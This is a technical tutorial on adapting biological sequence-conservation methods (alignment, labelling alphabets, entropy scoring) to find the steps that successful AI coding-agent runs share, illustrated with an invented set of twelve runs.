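# Finding what successful agent runs have in common with sequence conservation methods from biology

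## Why shared steps might reveal what matters, and the biology behind the idea

Biologists use statistical tools called sequence conservation methods to find the working parts of genes and proteins. They collect versions of the same gene from many species, line them up, and look for stretches that stayed the same while the rest changed. The calculations don't depend on the letters standing for chemicals. An AI agent's recorded actions are also an ordered list of symbols, so the same tools can pick out the steps that many successful attempts at a task have in common. It is harder to determine whether a common step contributed to the success.

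Researchers have used these tools outside biology before. In *When Process Mining Meets Bioinformatics*, Bose and van der Aalst (2011) aligned business event logs much as biologists align genes. In *Align-RUDDER*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to agents that learn in grid worlds and Minecraft. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) applies sequence analysis to agents built on language models.

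### Agents, runs and traces

An agent here is a trained model that acts in a loop. It issues a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it stops or reaches a set limit. Many agents in the research literature are small programs that learn by trial and error to move through a grid or a game. Those that write software or browse websites are mostly language models, which need additional software to give them tools, instructions and feedback. This software is called the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the model and harness as one unit in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. *Failure as a Process* (2026) supports this approach. It paired seven models with three scaffolds, and changing only the scaffold made a substantial difference to pass rates, which ranged from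 19% to 45% across the 21 combinations.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Its trace, which papers also call a trajectory or transcript, is the recorded sequence of actions and results. An event is a trace step with a label, such as "read a file", and the alphabet is the fixed set of labels.

A grader determines whether a run succeeded, because the trace alone does not settle it. In the simplest case, the grader checks the final state of the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the run succeeds only if the database holds a reservation. Software tests are the usual grader for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent resolves an issue when its changed code passes the tests for that issue and breaks none of the existing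 tests.

An auditor, meaning anyone who wants to know how an agent gets its results, often starts with a set of successful runs. The auditor asks which steps all the runs share, and whether the runs would have failed without those steps. Counting steps across successful runs can answer only the first question, because the second is about cause and effect. Some developers already give the first question to a language model. When only successful runs are available, *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to identify the non-obvious choices all the successful agents made, then write general rules based on them.

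The auditor would learn little from success rates alone. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs and found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures of working style, such as the number of actions or the share of them spent exploring. When the researchers split one agent's runs into random halves, the halves differed that much in only 6.4% of comparisons.

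### From conservation to function

A DNA sequence is a string over four letters, and a protein is a string over twenty. Copying errors, called mutations, change letters more or less at random. Many mutations make no difference to the organism and accumulate over generations. Others damage a part that the organism needs. Carriers of these mutations leave fewer descendants, so the mutations eventually disappear from the population. Biologists call this purifying selection. After tens of millions of years, the parts without a function have come to differ between species, while the working parts still look alike. Biologists see only the sequences that survived, and they infer that a stretch that stayed the same for so long, in so many species, probably does something. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes genomes as the product of a strong survivorship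 bias.

How strongly an unchanged letter suggests selection depends on how much time the species have had to diverge. Suppose a neutral letter, one whose changes make no difference, collects on average *b* changes along all the branches of the family tree that joins the species. If the changes arrive independently, the chance that the letter shows no change is e^(−*b*). An unchanged letter is strong evidence of selection when *b* = 10, where this chance is about 1 in 22,000, but very weak evidence when *b* = 1, where it is 37%. An earlier comparison of 240 placental mammals included 43 primates, but their branches made up only about a tenth of the total length. At such short distances, a lack of differences may only mean that mutations have had too little time to arise. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues, 2023) addressed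 this problem by aligning 239 primates, which gave 2.8 times the branch length of the earlier 43.

A conserved element is therefore one that appears in the same place, or in the same form, in more sequences than chance would explain. Biologists estimate what chance would explain with a background model, which gives the frequencies they would expect if nothing were conserved. An alignment arranges sequences in rows, with gaps inserted so that matching elements share a column. A motif is a short pattern that recurs across sequences, possibly with variations. A profile is a column-by-column statistical model of an alignment, which biologists use to score new sequences.

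Conservation can show that a stretch of DNA is important without showing what it does. According to Ponting, a comparison of 240 mammals found that at least 11.6% of the human genome, or 332 million of its 2.85 billion letters, is under evolutionary constraint. The researchers could locate about a third of this constraint to single letters. Half of that third lies outside the protein-coding sequence, and nobody has yet assigned it a function.

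Inferring function from conservation can also produce errors in both directions. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) note in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* that deleting large, highly conserved segments sometimes has no discernible effect on the organism. Another element may perform the same function, or the effect may be subtle or appear only in conditions that the laboratory did not reproduce. Mutation rates also vary along the genome, so a region that mutates slowly can look as if it is under selection. Ponting notes that the 240-mammal analysis did not account for this variation. Conversely, functional elements that are short-lived in evolutionary terms leave no lasting trace of conservation, as Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) argue in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. Kellis and colleagues conclude that a lack of conservation is not evidence for a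 lack of function. They add that many biologists regard altering the sequence and observing the effect on the organism as the gold standard of evidence. The equivalent for agents is a removal test, which blocks or deletes a step and measures the change in success rate.

### What plays each part for agents

| In evolution | In a set of agent runs |
|---|---|
| A gene or protein, written in letters | A trace, written in the labels of an alphabet |
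| Mutation | Random sampling, and differences between models and prompts |
| Purifying selection | A filter that keeps only successful runs, or training that rewards success |
| Common descent | A shared base model, teacher model, prompt or scaffold |
| Deletion of a stretch of DNA | A removal test |

Agent runs vary a lot, even on the same task. A language model writes by picking one small piece of text after another at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far the picks stray from the most likely choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten repetitions of every task. Even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness, the share of solved tasks changed from one repetition to the next. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these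 early differences grew into different strategies. A mutation in one letter of a biological sequence usually leaves the neighbouring letters unchanged, but an early change in a run alters what the agent sees next, and so can alter everything after it. Because the steps of a trace vary together, a background model that treats them as independent can understate how much agreement arises by chance.

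The match is loosest for selection. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all runs contain some step, that runs with the step succeed with probability *p*₁, and that runs without it succeed with probability *p*₀. Among the successes, the odds of finding the step are

*f* / (1 − *f*) × *p*₁ / *p*₀.

Keeping only successful runs multiplies the original odds that a run contains a step once, by *p*₁/*p*₀, the success rate with the step divided by the rate without it. If half of all runs contain a step that lifts the success rate from 50% to 60%, the step appears in about 55% of successes, an increase hardly anyone would notice. A useless step that appears in 95% of all runs also appears in 95% of successes. So a step that appears in nearly every success in a large set was either nearly universal among all runs or close to indispensable, and an auditor can't tell which from the successes alone.

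Natural selection compounds over generations. Ignoring chance, a variant with a 1% advantage per generation multiplies its odds by about 21,000 over a thousand generations. *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs*, a review of genes that do not code for proteins, describes a genome as information on a myriad of survival experiments over millions of years, whereas a successful agent run is the result of one experiment. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, is closer to evolution because it repeats the selection many times. But the reward often arrives only at the end of a run, so it can reinforce useless steps along with useful ones.

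Ancestry also works differently, because no run descends from another run. Runs resemble each other when they have a source in common, and a group of runs that share an origin is a lineage. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models that Bjarnason and colleagues used, is a version of another, Qwen3-32B, with further training for coding. A public model-sharing site has over 300 such offshoots of Qwen3-32B. Runs from the same source also share habits distinctive enough to identify the agent. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised the behaviour of 111 combinations of model, scaffold and settings in eight numbers, which left out success and the names of tools. They then matched each combination's behaviour on one half of the code repositories to its behaviour on the other half, and were right 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance. They acknowledge that some of that may come from differences in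 the mix of tasks. Even so, agreement among runs of one lineage poses the same problem as agreement among primates, and biologists' corrections for relatedness are relevant here too.

Bose and van der Aalst observe that biological sequences tend to be homogeneous, whereas traces from loosely structured processes vary a lot, differ in length because of loops, and may interleave concurrent activities. Patil and colleagues have to assume that their successful demonstrations follow one underlying strategy, which is the equivalent of biological sequences being related. If agents succeed by two quite different strategies, a search for common steps returns only the steps that both strategies share, which may be trivial.

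### Five reasons for a shared step

A step can appear in every successful run because it is necessary, meaning the task can't be completed without it. Patil and colleagues give the example of an agent that must take a key to unlock a door and get a treasure. The auditor hopes to find necessary steps, but a step can also appear in every success for four other reasons.

Successful runs may share a step because the environment forces it on every run. For example, a scaffold may accept only one way to end a run, or it can refuse to edit a file that the agent has not yet opened. Failed runs then contain the step too, so it cannot explain why some runs succeed and others fail.

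Agents may share a step because they inherited it, and prompts are an easily overlooked source. Under the prompt in *DARS* (2025), a method for improving coding agents, the agent must start with a script that reproduces the bug. Prompts in *CodeScout* (2026), on agents that search code, and *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), on writing tests and fixes together, require such a script before any fix, and some of their wording is identical. Runs from separate research projects can therefore have a common ancestor, and they will share the script whether or not it helps. Habits can also come from the agent itself. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents keep to fixed strategies however complex the task is.

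A marker is a step that accompanies success but does not cause it. For example, an agent might run the whole test suite one last time only when its fix already works, so that final check would be associated with success without contributing to it. Other features of a run, such as its length, can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the relation between length and success reversed depending on whether the comparison controlled for the agent or for task difficulty.

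The labelling can also create the agreement between runs. If one label covers every command that displays text, nearly all runs will share it. Even a sensible label such as "edit" hides differences. Badertdinov and Golubev report that Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the built-in editing tool under one scaffold and 37.0% under another. Labels can also be wrong. When six language models reached a consensus on the main type of action, Badertdinov and Golubev's automatic labeller matched it 82.4% of the time.

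Counting how often a step appears in successful runs can mislead. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models of late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple scaffold that let each model decide whether to write tests. MiniMax M2 wrote new test files in 302 of the 305 tasks it solved (99.0%) and in 191 of the 195 it failed (97.9%). An auditor who saw only the successful runs would rank test writing among the most important steps. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the same 500 tasks, and the researchers detected no new test file in 350 of those, so writing one was evidently not necessary for those 350 tasks. Writing tests may still help some models, and the detector recognised only Python files with test-like names, so GPT-5.2 could have checked its work in other ways.

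A step is necessary if the chance of success without it is zero, and sufficient if the chance of success with it is one. Taking the key is necessary for getting the treasure but not sufficient, because the agent must still unlock the door. A set of successful runs can disprove that a step is necessary, since one success without it is enough, but cannot prove that it is. If 31% of successful runs did without a step, eight independent successes would still all contain it about one time in twenty, and eight runs from one lineage are weaker evidence than eight independent ones. Successful runs provide no evidence about whether a step is sufficient, which only a failed run containing the step can disprove. A step can also matter without being necessary or sufficient. If an agent can locate a fault either by searching the code or by reading an error message, each method can contribute to success,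 but neither has to appear in every successful run.

### Twelve invented runs

The following data set is an invention, small enough to check by hand. It contains twelve runs at one task, the repair of a bug in a program, from three lineages, A, B and C. The alphabet has six labels:

- S: search the code
- R: read a file
- P: write a script that reproduces the bug
- E: edit the code
- T: run tests
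- U: submit the result

Most of the runs closely follow the order prescribed in the *DARS* prompt, in which the agent explores the repository, reproduces the error, edits the source and reruns its script.

| Run | Sequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | SRPETU | success |
| A2 | SRPETU | success |
| A3 | RPETU | success |
| A4 | SRPEETU | success |
| A5 | SRPETU | success |
| A6 | RPETETU | success |
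| B1 | SRETU | success |
| C1 | RSETU | success |
| A7 | SRPEU | failure |
| A8 | SRPEEU | failure |
| B2 | SREU | failure |
| C2 | RSETU | failure |

R, E, T and U occur in all eight successes, and P occurs in six.

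## Turning traces into sequences: choosing the alphabet

The conserved steps in the invented data set depend on its six labels. DNA comes with four letters, but an auditor has to choose the alphabet for agent runs. Broad labels make runs look alike. If every distinct command gets its own label, almost nothing looks conserved, because even two runs that open different lines of the same file don't match.

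Even in a reasonable alphabet, a very common label is likely to appear in every run by chance. *Your Agent Has a Genome* sorts steps into four types, and in its 347 runs 46.6% of steps were exploration and 3.3% were verification. Suppose an agent picked each step at random with these frequencies, in runs of nine steps, about the average length. The chance that a run would contain exploration is 1 − 0.534⁹, or 99.6%, and the chance that all of eight runs would contain it is 97%. All eight would contain verification in only about one in 47,000 sets of eight runs. Finding verification in all of eight successful runs would therefore be strong evidence of a pattern beyond chance, while finding exploration in all eight would be almost no evidence of one.

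### Labels written by hand

The four labels in *Your Agent Has a Genome* are explore (X), execute (E), plan (P) and verify (V). A short program checks the rules in a fixed order and assigns the first label that fits:

1. V, if the agent reads something it recently wrote, retries a tool immediately after an error, or compiles or tests code after a write.
2. X, if the agent searches the web, or reads something it has not accessed before.
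3. P, if the language model itself marked the step as reasoning or planning.
4. E, for everything else.

An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, writes a fix and runs the tests produces XXEV. But retrying a failed web search also counts as verification, so an auditor who finds V conserved can't tell whether the agents tested their work or repeated failed calls. Taken literally, the rules also count rereading an unchanged file as execution, because the file is neither new nor recently written. To use the alphabet on another scaffold, the auditor needs an adapter that assigns each of that scaffold's commands to one of the four labels.

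*Beyond Resolution Rates* uses thirteen labels that combine an action with the environment's response. Three cover locating code: browsing a whole file (Lb), reading part of one (Lt), and searching. Four cover edits: a clean edit (P), one that causes a syntax error (Ps), one that causes an import error (Pi), and a repeat edit of the same file (Pr). Four cover validation: a test run that passes (Vp), one that fails (Vf), one that crashes (Ve), and a script that reproduces the bug (Vr). The last two are environment setup (E) and a general label (G). Text-matching rules assign the labels from the recorded command and response.

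The extra labels can separate runs that look alike in a smaller alphabet. Two agents on the same scaffold tried to fix the same one-line bug in the Django web framework, taking 37 and 36 actions. The first made one clean edit and succeeded, while the second caused 28 syntax errors and failed. An adapter that maps all edits to E would give the broken edits the same symbol as the clean one. Even with thirteen labels, some groups are very mixed. G covers submitting, changing directory and an explicit "think" command, so a conserved G would be hard to interpret. The researchers report 18 parsing failures among 9,374 runs, but that count excludes cases where a rule ran without error and assigned the wrong label.

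Hand-made alphabets also leave some steps without a label. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) sorted 2,822 steps from 120 runs into eight categories. They mapped known tools automatically, and one author labelled the rest and discussed doubtful cases with colleagues. They excluded the 8.3% of actions that fitted no category. For conservation analysis, it is safer to keep such steps under a label like "other", because deleting a step makes the steps before and after it look adjacent.

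The same command can serve different purposes. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) assigns the use of an editing tool to the localization phase when the agent writes a test that reproduces the issue, to patching when it fixes the application, and to validation when it writes a test that checks the fix. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), a tool that follows this scheme, can label the test command pytest as localization before an edit and as validation after one. Such labels make a trace easier to read, but they also build an order into the sequences. If a test only counts as validation after an edit, validation follows an edit in every run by definition, and the auditor can't report that order as a finding.

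### Labels learned from the runs

Labels can also come from the data. Align-RUDDER (Patil et al.) clustered changes in the state of the environment and obtained 19 kinds of event, so different actions with the same effect share a label. This suits games better than programming. Reading a file doesn't change the code, so most of a coding agent's exploration would be missing from the sequence unless the state included what the agent had read.

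Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, builds longer labels out of short ones with byte-pair encoding, a compression method that developers of language models use to split text into pieces. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one symbol for each basic action.
2. Count every pair of adjacent symbols across all the sequences.
3. Add a new symbol for the most frequent pair, and replace that pair with it everywhere.
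4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, *K*.

In the twelve invented runs, the most frequent pair is ET, an edit followed by a test, which occurs ten times. After ET is merged into a single symbol, [ET], the most frequent pair is [ET] followed by U, which occurs nine times and is merged into [ETU]. Run A1 now reads S R P [ETU]. All eight successes contain [ETU], but only one of them, A4, still contains a separate E. An auditor who searched for E alone would conclude that most successful agents never edited the code.

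Someone has to decide when to stop merging. Oderinwale uses the V-measure, a score for clusterings:

*V* = 2*hc* / (*h* + *c*)

*h* = 1 − *H*(actions | procedure) / *H*(actions)

*c* = 1 − *H*(procedure | actions) / *H*(procedure)

A procedure is a merged symbol. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and *H*(actions | procedure) is the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the procedure is known. Homogeneity (*h*) is high when a procedure contains only actions that belong to it, and completeness (*c*) is high when actions that belong together end up in the same procedure. The score, *V*, rose with vocabulary size, levelled off between 128 and 256 symbols, and then fell. Oderinwale chose 192 symbols, where *V* peaked at 0.644.

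That size may not suit an auditor, because Oderinwale computed the scores against the agents' identities and took no account of success. The 192 symbols distinguish agents well, but the auditor wants steps that different lineages share. Merging can also turn a scaffold's design into a single symbol. Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed procedure, took 13 steps per run, and the merged vocabulary compressed all 300 of its runs to the same single symbol, leaving zero entropy. That symbol would be perfectly conserved, but it would show only that the scaffold always does the same thing.

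### Labels assigned by a language model

A language model can invent the labels as well as assign them. In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), the model first reads the runs in batches and proposes categories for actions and responses, then merges categories with similar meanings, and finally labels every step of each run from the merged list. The alternative is to give the model a fixed list. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides one with 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories, derived from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers.

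Such labels are useful only if different labellers assign them to the same steps. The usual measure of this agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of steps on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement varies widely, even for the same list of labels. Two researchers on Gao and colleagues' team independently coded 20 sentences from papers and reached a κ of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. A language model's agreement with one of them was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for sub-actions. On real traces, pairwise agreement among three models ranged from 0.685 to 0.851 for the ten actions, counting only passages that both models in a pair had picked out. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues,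 2026) used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label 947,383 steps with the same ten actions. On the 56 steps that a person also labelled, κ was only 0.30. The model labelled 22 of those steps as planning, compared with the person's 11, and none as memory operations, compared with the person's 13.

Some of this gap probably comes from the method. Zhao and colleagues also count disagreements about whether a step contains an action at all, which matched passages leave out, and 56 steps is a small sample. But when they split each model's runs on each task into random halves, the share of planning labels their labelling model gave one half predicted the share it gave the other with a reliability of 0.96. A labeller can therefore give stable results while disagreeing with a human about what planning is.

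Oderinwale reports the lowest agreement. Four language models served as judges, and agreement between models from different families was close to chance (κ below 0.05). GPT-4o put 38.1% of cases in one category, while Qwen-2.5-72B put 17.2% in the same category. The judges had to decide how an agent's response to a bug report departed from the correct patch, which takes much more judgement than labelling a step in a trace as reading or editing a file. The low agreement is a reason to distrust labels such as "sound plan", but we can infer little from it about labels such as "run tests".

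### Labels that create conservation or hide it

If one symbol means that the grader's tests passed, every success will contain that symbol by construction. The Vp label in *Beyond Resolution Rates* is a milder case, because it records the agent's own test run, which can pass when the grader's tests fail. Vp is still a marker of success, since a working fix makes tests pass, and telling an agent to "pass the tests" gives it no new method. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues add the word "success" or "fail" to the last response of each run. That suits their purpose of mapping an agent's routes to success, but it would ruin a search for conserved steps. Their labeller also reads the whole run at once and describes how valuable each response was, so it could rate an early discovery as useful because the run later succeeded.

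A scaffold can also prevent a label from ever appearing. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding, requires a command at every turn, so the adapter in *Your Agent Has a Genome* finds no planning steps in 2,000 SWE-agent runs. In the paper's own system, 12.6% of steps are planning. If an auditor pooled runs from both, planning could never be conserved, however much the models planned in the text around their commands. The auditor should treat planning in the SWE-agent runs as missing data or drop the label from the comparison.

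The invented run A6 shows how much a sequence can change with the alphabet. The table adds some detail to the run's seven steps and encodes them in the report's own alphabet, in the four labels as the SWE-agent adapter assigns them, and in the thirteen labels. The same letter can mean different things, as with P, which stands for a reproduction script in the first alphabet and a clean edit in the last.

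| What the agent did in run A6 | Six labels | Four labels | Thirteen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the whole file | R | X | Lb |
| Wrote a script that reproduces the bug | P | E | Vr |
| Edited the file, without errors | E | E | P |
| Ran tests, and one failed | T | V | Vf |
| Edited the same file again | E | E | Pr |
| Ran tests, and all passed | T | V | Vp |
| Submitted the result | U | V | G |

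Suppose also that four of the eight successful agents opened the whole file and the other four opened only part of it. Suppose that every run's first edit was clean, that every successful run ended with passing tests, and that the tests did not pass in the failed run C2.

| Alphabet | In all eight successes | Also in all four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels | X, E, V | X, E, V |
| Six labels | R, E, T, U | R, E, U |
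| Thirteen labels | P, Vp, G | P, G |

With six labels, testing (T) occurs in every success and in only one failure. With four labels, this difference disappears because the SWE-agent adapter counts submission as verification, so even runs that never tested anything contain a V. With thirteen labels, reading is no longer conserved because it is split between Lb and Lt. The label that best separates successes from failures is then Vp, which nearly restates the outcome.

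### Checking the alphabet

An auditor can repeat the analysis with a coarser and a finer alphabet. The three levels in the list by Gao and colleagues make this easy, since every fine category belongs to one sub-action and every sub-action to one action. A step conserved only at the coarsest level may be a collection of unrelated actions. A step that is no longer conserved at the finest level may still be real if agents have several ways of doing the same thing, so the auditor should read those steps in the original traces. Byte-pair encoding picks pairs because they are frequent, so the auditor can learn the merges on one half of the runs and look for conservation in the other half.

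The auditor should also have two labellers label the same sample and calculate κ for each label separately, since a good average can hide a useless label. Even with moderate error rates, requiring a step to appear in every success will discard many steps that really do occur in all of them. Badertdinov and Golubev's labeller had a match rate of 82.4%. If a labeller recognised a step that often, and its errors were independent from run to run, it would find a step that occurs once in each of eight successes in all eight only 21% of the time.

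Finally, labellers should not know how a run ended. The auditor can remove the grader's verdict, mix successes with failures, and show the labeller only the steps up to the current one. Zhao and colleagues came close to this by giving their model the eight preceding steps and the current observation. If labels include the environment's response, the auditor should also merge Vp, Vf and Ve into a single "ran tests" label and check whether the step is still more common among successes.

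## Aligning runs and scoring the shared positions

Once the traces are sequences over one alphabet, the auditor can look for events that occur in the same place in every successful run. The runs have to be aligned first, because a missing event shifts all the later ones. In the invented data, A1 is SRPETU and A3 is RPETU. A3 only leaves out the opening search, but the two runs differ at each of the first five positions. A single gap at the start of A3 lines up all five of its events with the matching events in A1. Alignment algorithms work out where to put such gaps.

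### Aligning two runs

An alignment's score is the sum of its columns' scores, which are usually positive where two events match and negative where they differ or one run has a gap. The best alignment has the highest total. There are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to align two runs of 100 events, so a program can't try them all. In 1970, Needleman and Wunsch published a method for proteins that finds the best alignment by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones.

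Let *F*(*i*, *j*) be the best score for aligning the first *i* events of one run with the first *j* events of the other. The last column of that alignment can take only three forms, so *F*(*i*, *j*) is the largest of these values:

- *F*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), if the column pairs event *x*ᵢ with event *y*ⱼ
- *F*(*i* − 1, *j*) + *g*, if it pairs *x*ᵢ with a gap
- *F*(*i*, *j* − 1) + *g*, if it pairs *y*ⱼ with a gap

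Here *s* is the score for a pair of events and *g* is the score for a gap, which is normally negative. The program starts with *F*(0, 0) = 0, fills in the rest of the table, and then walks back from the bottom right corner through the choices that produced each value. For two traces of 100 events, the table has only about 10,000 cells.

The next table aligns B1 (SRETU, down the side) with C1 (RSETU, along the top), scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap.

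| | Start | R | S | E | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| S | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| R | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| E | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| T | −4 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| U | −5 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Two alignments tie for the best score of 2, each with four matches and two gaps. One lines up the R events and puts each S opposite a gap, while the other lines up the S events and puts each R opposite a gap. A program that returns a single alignment chooses between them arbitrarily. If mismatches carry no penalty, the best alignment pairs S with R and R with S, for a score of 3, and neither step appears to be shared.

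*Process Diagnostics Using Trace Alignment* (Bose and van der Aalst, 2011) compares three alignments of the traces abcac and acacad. With the scores used above, the alignment with four matches scores highest. If a match earns 2 points and a mismatch earns 1, an alignment with only one match ties with it. If each gap earns a point, the highest-scoring of the three places the traces end to end and matches no events.

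Agent developers already use a simple version of this method. If a match scores one point and mismatches and gaps score zero, the best score is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of events that occurs in both runs in the same order. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (2026), a paper on training agents, compares runs this way. The alternative was the longest common prefix, which ignores all agreement after the first difference. B1 and C1, for example, differ at the first event but share a subsequence of four events.

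*A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), which covers agents that operate apps through the screen, describes a similar change in grading. Some benchmarks require an agent to repeat a reference run exactly, so they fail agents that explore first or find another valid route. AndroidArena requires only that the reference run be a subsequence of the agent's actions. Other benchmarks check for critical states that people marked in advance.

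One advantage of a common prefix is that both runs are guaranteed to pass through the same states during it, provided they start in the same state and the environment is deterministic. After the first different action, the states may differ, so two aligned edits may change different files.

### Aligning many runs

For more than two runs, the usual total is the sum-of-pairs score, which adds up the pairwise scores for all pairs of rows:

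SP = Σ score(row *h*, row *k*), over all pairs with *h* < *k*

Extending the table to *n* runs of length *l* takes on the order of 2ⁿ*l*ⁿ steps, or about 10⁴⁰ for 20 runs of 50 events. Most programs therefore use a shortcut called progressive alignment:

1. Arrange the runs in a guide tree, a diagram that puts the most similar runs on neighbouring branches.
2. Align the most similar runs with each other.
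3. Follow the tree, aligning finished alignments with each other as if each were a single run, until all the runs are in one alignment.

When the program compares two columns in step 3, it adds up the scores for every pair of events, one from each column. It can't correct a gap it misplaced earlier. In the invented data, A1, A2 and A5 are identical and would be aligned first, so the largest lineage would set the layout for the others.

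*Process-oriented Iterative Multiple Alignment for Medical Process Mining* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents an alternative that starts with a quick, rough alignment, then repeatedly takes out one trace and realigns it with all the others. This realignment can never make the sum-of-pairs score worse. On three hospital logs of 74 to 171 traces, the final scores were only about 0.5% to 2% better than with a guide tree. On artificial logs of 1,000 traces they were 12% to 17% better, and even adding the traces in random order gave a better starting point than the guide tree. For 833 traces from a Dutch hospital, the new method took about five hours, compared with an estimated 14 days.

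Small differences in score can still affect the findings. In one of the hospital logs, which recorded examinations of injured patients, the guide tree scattered some neck examinations across sparsely filled columns. The researchers' usual filter for rare columns then removed 5.0% of the neck examinations, so some patients appeared to have had none. Someone auditing agent runs could miss a conserved step for the same reason.

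Chen, Yang and colleagues also forbid mismatches, so each column contains only one label. Under that rule, one of the best alignments of the eight invented successes is:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | S | R | – | P | E | – | – | T | U |
| A2 | S | R | – | P | E | – | – | T | U |
| A3 | – | R | – | P | E | – | – | T | U |
| A4 | S | R | – | P | E | – | E | T | U |
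| A5 | S | R | – | P | E | – | – | T | U |
| A6 | – | R | – | P | E | T | E | T | U |
| B1 | S | R | – | – | E | – | – | T | U |
| C1 | – | R | S | – | E | – | – | T | U |

R, E, T and U each have a full column. S occurs in six runs, but column 1 holds only five because C1 reads before it searches. The program could put all six S events in one column, but C1's R would then need a column of its own. Pairs of runs disagree over S and R 26 times in that layout and 22 times in the one shown, so keeping the full R column gives the better sum-of-pairs score.

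Alignments with the same score can match different edits. Run A6 edits, fails a test, edits again and passes. The table puts its first edit in the full E column, but an alignment with the same score puts its second edit there. The column may therefore contain an edit that did not fix the bug.

### Trace alignment in business processes

Process mining is the analysis of organisations' event logs, such as records of the steps in handling an insurance claim. Bose and van der Aalst introduced multiple alignment to this field in *Trace Alignment in Process Mining* (2010). They derived their scores from the log because office work has no equivalent of biologists' standard tables of how readily one amino acid replaces another.

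They also replaced the single gap score *g* with *I*(*a*, *b*), the score for inserting or deleting activity *b* directly after activity *a*. In their example from programming, reading a file makes sense after opening it but not after closing it. An auditor of coding agents could set a low penalty for an extra test after an edit and a high penalty for any event after the submission.

They argue that the essential activities "form the backbone of the process and should be conserved". To find this backbone, they take the most common activity in each column, which gives a consensus sequence. They tried the method on three logs:

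- An artificial log of telephone repairs had 1,104 traces, of which 77 were distinct. In one group of similar traces, the consensus was to register the telephone, analyse the defect, carry out a complex repair and test it. Informing the customer could happen at several points, so it was spread over several columns.
- The log of a Dutch rental agency had 210 cases and 74 kinds of activity. Planning the first inspection was among the activities that all the traces in one group shared. In one case, the agency had offered a flat to a new tenant before the final inspection.
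- A Dutch municipality's log had 2,075 requests for building permits. In one group, one request had not gone to the fire department. For another, officials prepared a decision without first verifying the departments' responses.

The case studies show that alignment is good at finding unusual cases, but they don't test whether the backbone is essential. Officials could evidently prepare a decision without the verification step, though nearly all the other traces in the group included it. Rules probably explain much of the agreement in such logs, just as a scaffold can force every agent to take the same step. Showing that the backbone is essential would require a comparison with cases that had bad outcomes, or the equivalent of a removal test.

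### Scoring the columns

In a large alignment, many columns are partly full, so the auditor needs a score to rank them. Let *p*ₐ be the share of label *a* among the events in a column, leaving out gaps. The simplest conservation score is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₐ log₂ *p*ₐ

If gaps are ignored, a column's entropy is zero when it contains only one label, and rises as the labels become more mixed. In an alignment without mismatches, every column has zero entropy, so entropy can't distinguish a full column from a nearly empty one. Bose and van der Aalst avoid this by counting the gap as another label. Their information score is 1 − *H*/*H*ₘₐₓ, where *H* is the column's entropy with gaps included and *H*ₘₐₓ is the entropy if all labels and the gap were equally common.

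Shannon entropy takes no account of how common a label is overall. Wang and Samudrala (2006), in *Incorporating background frequency improves entropy-based residue conservation measures*, scored proteins with relative entropy, which compares the column with background frequencies *q*:

RE(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ₐ log₂(*p*ₐ/*q*ₐ)

For a full column with a single label, the score is log₂(1/*q*ₐ). The eight invented successes contain 47 events, of which 10 are E and 8 are R. With these frequencies as the background, the full E column scores log₂(47/10) = 2.23 bits and the R column scores log₂(47/8) = 2.55 bits. Reading scores higher because two agents edited twice and none read twice, not because it matters more to the repair. The background corrects only for common labels agreeing more often by chance.

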